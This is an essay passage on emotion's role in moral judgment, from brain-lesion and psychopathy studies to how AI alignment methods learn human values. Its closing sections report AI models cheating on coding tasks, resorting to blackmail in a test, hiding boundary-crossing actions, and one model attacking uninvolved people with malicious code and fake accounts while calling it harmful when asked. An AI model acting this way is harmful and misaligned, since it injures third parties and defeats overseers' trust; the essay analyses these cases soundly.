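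Some people probably are dumbfounded at times, but not necessarily because feeling caused their verdict. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, mention a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults that a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected in less than a minute, without discussing its arguments. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people rarely discuss taboo acts, so they learn that such acts are wrong without learning why. Someone can likewise know that the earth goes round the sun without having learned why.

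The interviews show only that people had run out of reasons. Pascal thought that reasons run out for everything we know, since proofs have to start somewhere. A follower of Scheler could say that the students had reached such a starting point, but many people once found bans on interracial marriage just as obvious, without having a good reason for them.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

The strongest evidence that emotion affects moral judgment comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients who remained intelligent but made disastrous decisions about money, work and friends. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested them with a card game. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but led to losses that exceeded the winnings over time. The other two paid $50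 a card but left players better off. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while the patients kept returning to the bad ones.

The patients might have been unusually attracted by rewards, or might not have minded losses. To find out, the researchers reversed the game, so that the losses came immediately and the gains later. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, the patients still chose badly, which suggested that they were insensitive to future consequences, whether gains or losses. Damasio thought that bodily feelings steered healthy players away from the bad decks before they could say which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland later questioned people more carefully as they played, and found that many knew more about the decks than Damasio had assumed. The game supports Railton's view that damage to affect goes with poor learning, but it doesn't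 show how much of the learning depends on feeling.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with such damage, twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain, and twelve healthy people. The six patients had largely normal intelligence but little empathy, guilt or embarrassment. They answered like the other two groups when a scenario had no moral content or involved only indirect harm, such as diverting the train. Their answers differed on some of the 21 scenarios in which a person directly harms someone.

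In eight of these, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly all the healthy people and every patient judged the act unacceptable. The other thirteen were harder, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. In these, the patients' odds of approving were about five times those of either comparison group, and a larger share of patients approved in every case.

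This is what Greene predicted. But all the patients gave the normal answer in the eight easy scenarios. Healthy people had rated these as upsetting as the hard ones, so the patients lacked the normal emotion there too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, which settle the easy cases but conflict in the hard ones. Emotion therefore seems to affect judgment mainly when a person's principles conflict.

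All six patients were injured as adults, after learning right from wrong with normal emotions. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people with such damage from early childhood more often approved of breaking rules or hurting others for their own benefit. This is some evidence that people need feeling to learn morality, though early brain damage can disrupt learning in many ways.

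Other studies also associate emotion with refusing to do harm. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites an experiment by Giovanna Moretto and colleagues that measured how much people sweated while considering such dilemmas. Healthy people who sweated more were less likely to approve of harming someone for the greater good, and the patients approved without showing this reaction first. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016), McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. These patients showed more emotional arousal than healthy people and approved less often of sacrificing someone.

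Recent work on dementia largely agrees. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (2026), a review, finds that people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes consistently favour sacrificing one person to save more. Unlike the six patients, they have particular trouble with the easy scenarios, perhaps because dementia damages more of the brain. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (2025) links weaker aversion to harming others to thinning of the cortex in and around the same region.

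In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can accept or leave them both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers *more* often than other people, apparently out of anger, so it is too simple to say that they just feel less. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that altered emotion cannot simply explain both results. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, propose that the region helps to regulate emotions, which would explain the anger better than a general lack of feeling.

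The patients also pay too little attention to intentions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that they judge mostly by results, so they may see little wrong with trying to poison someone if the victim survives. This lets May argue that the damage impairs their reasoning about other people as well as their feelings.

### Is Kantian ethics a rationalised emotion?

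In "The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul" (2008), Greene argued that Kantian theories rationalise judgments that come largely from emotion. His research began with a 2001 brain-scanning study, in which stories like the footbridge case produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion. People who approved of the harmful acts in these stories were also slow to answer, as though they had to overcome a feeling.

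Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that the scans compared different stories rather than different answers, so the scans did not show that people who refuse to push the man use different brain areas from people who approve. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues had already found in 2009 that the slow answers came from a few stories in which hardly anyone approved of the act.

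Quinlan and Cohen also object to calling every approval utilitarian. Doing so assumes that people reason in only two ways, that each way always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. Someone who answers at random, or who doesn't care what happens to the man on the footbridge, would count as a utilitarian half the time or more. This objection also applies to Koenigs and colleagues' label for their patients' answers, but not to the finding that those answers were unusual.

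Even if emotion explains why most people refuse to push the man, Kant's reason for refusing may still be a good one. A Kantian can argue that pushing him would use him merely as a means, and that argument doesn't depend on how she feels. But she should be careful about citing the popularity of her verdict as support for her principle, since many people may share the verdict only because pushing someone feels horrible. Utilitarians should be equally careful, because the finding that brain damage makes people more likely to reach their verdict doesn't support it.

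### Psychopathy

People with psychopathic traits tend to be charming, dishonest and impulsive, and to lack empathy and guilt. If moral judgment requires feeling, they should be bad at it. The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 with a task from research on children. Children as young as three say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting someone would still be wrong. Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders about similar acts. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychopathic offenders tended to say all the acts would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them. Blair thought they could not tell the two kinds of rule apart because other people's distress did not move them.

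An offender who wants to seem reformed has a good reason to call every act in a moral judgment task wrong. Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that offenders had to sort the acts into two groups, which made this strategy less useful. Among 109 offenders, the total psychopathy score did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some individual psychopathic traits did.

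Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in either. Marshall and colleagues counted approval of sacrificing one person to save several as unusual, although many moral philosophers would approve.

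The standard dilemmas may not detect how psychopathy affects moral judgment. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports that psychopathic traits affect judgments about frightening people much more than judgments about injuring them. Everyone has heard that it is wrong to injure people, so a person can repeat this without feeling anything. Fewer people have learned a rule about how badly a particular threat would frighten someone, so a person who doesn't respond to others' fear may have little basis for judging it. This fits both Blair's theory and the view that feeling draws attention to facts that reasoning needs.

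It isn't clear that psychopathic people lack the relevant feelings. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a review that found little evidence that people who score high on the standard psychopathy checklist differ from others in empathy. If their empathy is ordinary, their ordinary moral judgments don't show that people can judge well without it. Philosophers on both sides have therefore relied too heavily on psychopaths as evidence.

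### What Kant and Scheler can take from this

Scheler claimed that a mind that could only perceive and think would be blind to values, but no one in these experiments had such a mind. The six patients had felt ordinary emotions for decades and could still become angry. When they refused to abandon the baby, they may have been fully aware that this would be wrong, or they may have judged it correctly without perceiving the wrongness, as a colour-blind driver can correctly report a red light. The evidence from early brain damage supports only the more modest claim that people need feeling to acquire moral concepts.

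Railton gives Scheler's followers an account, missing from Scheler's own work, of how feeling could become reliable. Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, connect this brain region with learning to benefit other people as well as learning to win at cards. But a learning system tracks whatever rewards and punishes it, which may or may not be what is valuable. The feelings of a slave-owner's son also adjusted to experience, in a household that profited from slavery. Bechara and his colleagues had decided in advance which decks were bad, but nobody can fix in advance which acts are cruel and then let people learn this from rewards.

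The findings don't affect Kant's claim that only reason can justify a moral principle, since he already allowed that feeling might explain how people judge. But the patients are a problem for the view that knowing the principles and being able to reason is enough to apply them well. They performed normally on most tests of reasoning, yet they neglected intentions, which a Kantian has to consider to know what maxim someone is acting on.

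On motivation, the evidence gives Hume some support. As Marshall and colleagues report, Maaike Cima and others concluded from a 2010 study that psychopathic offenders know right from wrong but don't care. Kant never said that everyone who knows the moral law obeys it, so he could accept this. His view requires only that reason can move some people without help from a prior desire, which would be hard to test because everyone has desires. Scheler could say that these offenders know about values without feeling them, so he would not expect them to be moved. Hume would expect the same for the simpler reason that he thinks knowledge alone moves nobody.

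None of the experiments measured moral worth. Suppose one of the six patients helped a stranger because he knew he should, but felt nothing for her. He would be a real example of Kant's man who helps without sympathy. Electrodes on his skin could confirm the lack of emotion, but that wouldn't change Kant's view that he deserves full credit or Schopenhauer's view that he is repellent.

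## What this means for systems meant to track human values

Companies that build AI systems want them to act according to human values, a goal that researchers call *alignment*. In this field, "values" usually means the things people care about, not values in Scheler's sense. A miser's values in this everyday sense include his coins. A system could therefore learn exactly what people value and still be wrong about what is valuable, if the people it learned from were wrong. Most developers leave that problem aside and begin by finding out what people care about, which they can do by looking at what people choose, asking them what matters, or trying to learn what they feel.

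### Learning from choices

The usual method relies on choices. Suppose the colleague whose report the manager mocked tells a chatbot about it that evening. One possible reply says that this sounds humiliating and asks whether he wants to think about what to do next. Another gives him five tips for writing clearer reports. A paid rater reads both and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of such choices and use them to train a *reward model*, a program that gives every reply a score. If r_a and r_b are the scores of replies a and b, the probability that a rater picks a is

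P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say the sympathetic reply scores 3 and the list of tips scores 1, a gap of 2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1 divided by 1.135 is about 0.88, the formula predicts that raters will pick the sympathetic reply 88% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 101 would give the same prediction as 3 and 1.

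Training adjusts the scores until the predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A later method, direct preference optimisation, uses the same kind of choices but no separate reward model.

Scheler might have liked that learning values from raters' choices requires no definitions. Raters can pick the kinder reply without being able to define kindness, just as a visitor can find a room friendly before she knows why. This is an advantage if value words are not shorthand for neutral descriptions.

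### What one score leaves out

A prediction of 88% could mean that every rater wavers a little, or that 88 raters in 100 firmly prefer the sympathetic reply and 12 firmly prefer the tips, perhaps because those 12 come from places where people find sympathy from strangers intrusive. The formula does not distinguish between these cases.

The score also leaves out why raters chose a reply. One rater may pick the sympathetic reply because it is kind, another because it is short, and a third because it takes the user's side. If many raters choose for the third reason, the chatbot will learn to flatter. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that one value can lead to opposite behaviours. Someone who cares about her community may defend a polluting factory because it brings jobs, while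 her neighbour opposes it out of the same concern. They also describe an employee who values honesty but temporarily withholds information from a client on his manager's instructions, so anyone inferring his values from his behaviour during that time would get them wrong.

Scheler's ranking raises a more technical difficulty. Suppose we read it as a strict priority, so that the smallest gain in a higher value outweighs any amount of a lower one. A score can still represent this if the number of options is finite. For example, if health and pleasure each have 100 levels, from 0 to 99, we can multiply the health level by 100 and add the pleasure level. One extra level of health then adds 100 points, while the largest possible difference in pleasure is worth only 99.

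This stops working if both quantities can vary continuously, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954. Suppose health and pleasure can each take any value from 0 to 1, and options with more health always rank higher, with pleasure only breaking ties. Mathematicians call such an ordering *lexicographic* because dictionaries work this way: the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters match. Among the options with health of exactly 0.5, the one with the most pleasure must score higher than the one with the least, so the scores at this level of health span an interval. The same is true at every other level, and the intervals can't overlap, because every option with more health must score above every option with less. We therefore need a separate interval for every number between 0 and 1. Each interval contains at least one fraction, and no two intervals share one, so there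 would have to be at least as many fractions as there are numbers between 0 and 1. But we can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can include every number between 0 and 1, so no such scoring exists.

Debreu's result matters less in practice than it might seem, because computers store quantities with limited precision. A developer could therefore give one value strict priority over another by using very large weights. But a reward model learns its weights from raters, who routinely make trade-offs, so it will normally learn that enough pleasure makes up for a small loss of health.

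Strict priority is also only one reading of Scheler, and not the most plausible. He ranked kinds of value, but he can allow that a violinist should sell her instrument to pay for her child's medicine. On a reading that allows this, a single score might match every choice a wise person would make, but it would not represent the difference in kind between the values. It would show that the medicine scored higher, but not that the violinist gave up something the medicine does not replace, which she may rightly grieve over.

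### Preferences in place of values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 to find out how they treated values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, while 9% based values on principles. Most (87%) treated alignment as maximising utility, which in practice means getting the highest score, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

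These figures probably exaggerate how far the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues found their papers by searching for work that cited four influential ones, and three of the four describe training from human choices, so the search would mostly find papers on similar methods. Some of their categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each paper, and they agreed about 85% of the time on whether it dealt with preferences or principles, but only about half the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The main finding is still believable, and some of the researchers under review had made the same point about their own work. The OpenAI team that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022 acknowledged that they had aligned it with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, and not with human values in any broader sense.

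Smart and colleagues trace the habit of inferring what people want from what they do to the theory of revealed preference in economics. By that standard, Scheler's heavy smoking would show that he valued cigarettes above his health, whatever he wrote in his books. An economist can argue that his behaviour was better evidence of his values than his books were, but many smokers want to stop. A system that only supplied them with cigarettes would miss something they care about.

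Choices may also be a poor guide to values because researchers collect them in artificial settings. M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton, made this point in a talk that Ross (2026) reports in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*. In one common test of generosity, a participant at a computer gets $10 and decides how much to share with an anonymous stranger. Crockett called this a "narrow sliver" of the ways people are generous. Someone who keeps the whole $10 may still spend every Sunday with a sick neighbour. A rater who compares two AI replies written for a person she will never meet is choosing in a similarly artificial setting.

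### Asking people what they attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed asking people about their reasons. They adopted the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea of values as standards that people use in choosing and do not treat as mere means. For example, a woman looking for a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend checks that it is open and that they can talk intimately there. Only the second standard expresses a value, because it concerns something she cherishes.

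Five hundred people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, each considered how a chatbot should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl who was thinking about having an abortion. GPT-4 interviewed them about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to at the time, rather than the slogans many people begin with when they discuss such a subject. It then summarised the answers on a "values card". One participant wanted the chatbot to help the girl find people in her life with more experience. Another wanted it to help her make her own choice without pushing any agenda.

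Participants then read short stories about someone who moves from one of these values to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. When most agreed that the person had, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows, and 89% of participants thought it was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest.

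A moral graph keeps much of the information that a score leaves out, including people's reasons and the type of situation each judgment applies to. Its arrows resemble what Scheler called preferring, since nobody deduces them. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise did not want to rely on a final justification, and they gave Kant's categorical imperative as an example of one. But each arrow applies only in its own context, unlike Scheler's ranking.

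The moral graph's arrows are less trustworthy than the 89% figure suggests. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers told it to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Participants may have agreed because the stories were persuasive, a risk that Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. People can also find a procedure fair when its result is wrong. Huck Finn's neighbours, for example, might have been satisfied with a moral graph they had all helped to draw, even if it endorsed slavery.

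One result supports the method. A value the researchers called "informed autonomy" came from a participant who had considered an abortion herself. It rose to the top of the graph as more people took part, although the program had no information about whose experience was relevant. It fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is some evidence that people can recognise insight in someone who has had an experience they haven't.

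Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on such a graph to later work. In 2025 all three joined other researchers in *Full-Stack Alignment*, which extends the approach from chatbots to institutions such as markets and governments. The paper calls for "thick" models of value that can distinguish people's lasting values from what they happen to want.

### A chatbot's portrait of its users

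Another way to learn people's values is to infer them from ordinary conversation. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Participants talked about their jobs, friends, films and dinners. They also filled in a 57-question questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures how much someone cares about each of 19 values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The researchers then had a language model answer the same questions on each person's behalf, using only the chats.

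A second paper on the study, *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* by Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026), reports the main result, a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the model's scores and the participants' own. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of scores gave the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The model came within one point of a person's own answer 64% of the time. Random guesses on the questionnaire's six-point scale would do so between a third and half of the time, so the model had learned something, but not much.

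It is also unclear which portrait was wrong when they differed. One participant found that she had misread some questions that the model had understood. Another, who is Korean, said she had kept to the middle of the scale out of habit. Five of the 20 participants ended up preferring the model's portrait to their own. The questionnaire records stated judgments, so a correlation with it measures agreement between two fallible sources.

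At the end of the study, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is better evidence about the participants than about AI. Their average age was 23, the researchers had recruited them through personal and professional networks, and some changed their view of themselves on the spot after reading the model's explanations. Yun and her co-authors warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses what it has learned about someone to persuade her instead of helping her. Scheler had noticed the same danger in people, since a cruel person needs to grasp what his victim feels.

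### Feelings as evidence

If Scheler is right that values first come to light in feeling, researchers should also want to know what people feel. In *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) suggested that developers start from emotional systems that humans share with other mammals, including play, grief, fear, rage, lust, care and a drive to seek things out. Human thought and several thousand years of culture have built on these. An AI system that started with a model of these emotions might need fewer examples to learn what a particular person cares about.

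A list of seven basic drives could help a system predict people, but it includes fear and rage along with care, and nothing in the biology shows that any of them is correct. Scheler rejected the idea that every kind of love is a disguised form of one drive, and he would hardly have accepted a reduction to seven.

Sensors that track heart rate or tone of voice detect a bodily condition, but the feelings that might disclose a value are about something. No system could tell from a racing pulse alone whether Ruth was indignant at the manager or late for her train. To learn what her feeling was about, someone would have to look at the situation or ask her.

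Feelings are therefore most useful in combination with choices and judgments. For example, a man might drink every night, say that his family matters most to him, and feel ashamed in the morning. A system that relied only on his choices would recommend more alcohol. His judgment and his shame are both evidence against that recommendation, and although they may influence each other, they are less likely to both be wrong than his choices on two different evenings. Their agreement doesn't prove that he is right, since someone can also be ashamed of a harmless habit that his parents condemned. If a developer merged the three kinds of evidence into one score, the conflict between them would be lost. A system that kept them separate could at least detect the conflict and ask him about it.

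### Written principles

Kant would have objected to all of this, because no record of what people choose, say or feel can establish what they ought to do. The nearest thing to his approach is to give a system written principles. In a method called constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles, and a language model picks whichever of two replies fits them better. Developers then train the chatbot on these picks much as they would on the choices of human raters. The principles are also turned into scores, but anyone can read and criticise the text behind them. Principles can also rule out things that raters enjoy. A principle against ridicule would count against a reply that mocked the user, even if most raters laughed at it.

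The resemblance to Kant is limited. His moral law comes from a person's own reason, whereas a chatbot gets a list of particular rules from a company. Kant would not call someone autonomous if she obeyed such a list only because an employer had trained her to.

Klingefjord and colleagues complain that the principles are too vague to guide anyone. In their example, an exhausted parent writes that her son hates taking the Ritalin his doctor prescribed and that his teachers get angry when he doesn't take it. Asked to choose the most relevant principle for its answer, Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model from 2023, picked one about supporting life, liberty and personal security. It is hard to tell from that principle how to answer her. Another vague principle, from a public consultation, was to choose the reply with "the most good qualities".

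Kant thought that applying rules takes practised judgment, and Anthropic has moved towards relying on it. The much longer constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 explains the reasons behind its principles and mostly favours judgment over fixed rules. That answers part of the complaint about vagueness, but much then depends on whether the system can recognise what a situation calls for.

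### Tracking cruelty without feeling it

Nobody knows whether today's AI systems feel anything. If they don't, Scheler's claim that a mind without feeling would be blind to values seems to count against trusting them with moral questions.

An instrument can track a quality without experiencing it. The colour meter in a paint shop shines light on a sample and measures how much is reflected at each wavelength. It can match a red more exactly than most customers could, without seeing the colour. Yun, Taranova and colleagues borrow a similar example from the philosopher Don Ihde, who observed that a thermometer gives people a number in place of the sensation of warmth. Many of their participants reached the same view without having read any philosophy, and distinguished sharply between understanding values and having them.

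Scheler can accept this reply, since the system would still be like the colour-blind driver at the traffic lights. For many purposes that hardly matters. The colleague who asks a chatbot whether the manager treated him badly needs a correct answer, and it may not matter to him whether the chatbot has ever felt an emotion.

A language model does not need a short definition of charm to track it, so such tracking may be possible even if, as Scheler argued, a charming tune, child and village have no neutral property in common. The model learns from text in which people describe things and also call them charming, cruel or fair, and it can pick up patterns too complicated for anyone to state. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such patterns in the internal activity of several models by training simple detectors for six moral concerns: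 care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The detectors picked out six different patterns, whereas they should all have picked out the same one if the models represented only a general category of "morally bad". The six patterns did overlap more than those for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. So a model can represent different moral concerns separately even when its training rewards are single numbers.

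The standard behind colour meters goes back to experiments in the 1920s in which people with normal sight matched coloured lights by eye. Someone had to see colours before anyone could build a machine to measure them. A language model similarly depends on writers and raters who have felt the cruelty of a joke or a blow. The model may not need feelings to track human values, but it may still need to learn from people who have them.

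Thermometers eventually measured temperature more reliably than people could by touch. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has just been in snow, but we trust the thermometer because instruments that work on different principles give the same reading, and the readings fit well-tested laws of physics. We have no comparable check on judgments about cruelty. A model trained on the judgments of everyone in Huck's town could average out individual slips and moods, but it would consistently classify helping Jim as theft. It might do better by looking for contradictions, such as the one between treating Jim as property and keeping promises to him. Rawls recommended this method to people, and a model that used it would run the same risk of reaching judgments that are consistent with each other but wrong.

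### How good is the advice?

In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, people rated a model's moral advice slightly higher than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this result along with less favorable ones from earlier studies, in which models endorsed abstract principles but contradicted them in particular cases, and changed their moral justifications to suit what they could infer about the person asking. Those studies appeared between 2022 and 2024, so newer models may do better.

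High ratings are evidence that a model can give advice readers approve of, which training on raters' choices should achieve. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a stricter test proposed by Julia Haas and colleagues. They distinguish performance, what a model does on a given occasion, from competence, the underlying knowledge that should produce it. One way to look for competence is to change the details of a case. The verdict should change if the colleague had asked for the mocking voice, but not if his name were Peter instead of Paul. A model that passed many tests like this would be tracking what matters in the case and not just reproducing the style of a wise answer, though it could still lack feeling altogether.

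It is harder to say now than it was a few years ago whether models lack emotion. In 2026 Anthropic researchers identified patterns inside a Claude model that correspond to emotion concepts such as calm and desperation. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model cheated more often on programming tasks and resorted to blackmail more often in a test scenario. Like emotions in people, these patterns affect conduct, but the finding doesn't show that the model feels desperate. It also gives little support to the hope that emotion would make machines good, since strengthening the pattern made the model behave worse, as desperation often does with people.

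### Bodies and habits

Crockett thinks that moral knowledge depends on more than any of these tests can measure. The essay *What AI Can't Know* (December 2026) discusses attempts to build AI systems that teach Buddhist ethics, including chatbots that offer advice in the style of the Dalai Lama. Crockett believes that ethical wisdom is embodied and grows between people. The essay describes an afternoon Crockett spent lying in the grass under aspens with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery. Crockett worried for weeks about having been too distracted to be fully present. A chatbot can quote Buddhist texts at any hour, but it cannot be physically present with someone in this way.

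The example is good evidence that a chatbot could not have replaced Halifax. Crockett learned that afternoon by failing to pay attention to someone who might soon die, and no quotation would have taught the lesson as well. The example is weaker evidence about whether a chatbot can tell right from wrong. Many people have learned from letters and novels by writers they never met, and those who know grief can recognise an accurate description of it whoever wrote it. Crockett's argument also helps explain why those writers had something to describe. If people learned ethics mainly from chatbots and spent less time with one another, the next generation of models might have less such knowledge to learn from.

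In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (September 2026), the bioethicist Larry Churchill argues that ethics requires a sensibility that people build up from emotion, imagination, memory and habit as well as reasoning. On this view, a system could reason superbly about ethical problems and still fail to recognise one when it arose. Churchill remarks that ethics, unlike music and mathematics, "has no prodigies", and he thinks this sensibility takes time and the correction of mentors to develop.

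Churchill is right that solving a problem differs from noticing it. The patients with prefrontal damage, for example, could reason normally but neglected people's intentions. But he has not shown that noticing requires emotion. A smoke alarm draws attention to a fire without feeling fear, and developers could train a system to look for people its plans might hurt. Such training would probably work better for familiar kinds of harm than for new ones, just as people with psychopathic traits seem to judge injuries more normally than threats.

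He also mentions AI agents that crossed ethical and legal boundaries and then hid what they had done. He thinks this suggests that any moral awareness they had was based on reward and punishment, whereas mature people follow ethical norms out of respect for them. Although he criticizes pure reasoning, this distinction is very similar to Kant's. The agents resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because it is good for business and might stop if he were sure that no one would find out.

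### A model that called the attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted people who had nothing to do with the test, though no one was harmed. According to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

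The institute then replayed the situation in simulation, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were only simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

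Mythos 5 could therefore classify the attack correctly. By the standard of the colour meter, it tracked the harm, at least when someone asked. But its actions did not match its judgment, so a developer who tests only a system's moral judgments may learn very little about how it behaves.

Scheler's theory and Hume's view that knowledge alone moves nobody both suggest that the model knew about the harm without feeling it, and that feeling it would have stopped the model. The experiments did not test this, because they did not vary feeling, and there are other explanations. The model may have considered the harm only when asked about it, and not while it was working on its task, which would be the failure of noticing that Churchill describes. Or its training may have rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that the harm counted for little even when the model took it into account. A Kantian could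 add that it has always been possible to know the moral law and still disobey it.

People with ordinary feelings show the same gap, as when a drinker who is ashamed every morning opens another bottle in the evening. To test whether anything like feeling would help, researchers would have to alter that state in a model without changing its judgments, then see whether the model attacked less. The result would be hard to interpret, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may act differently than it would towards people it believes are real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of failed alignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
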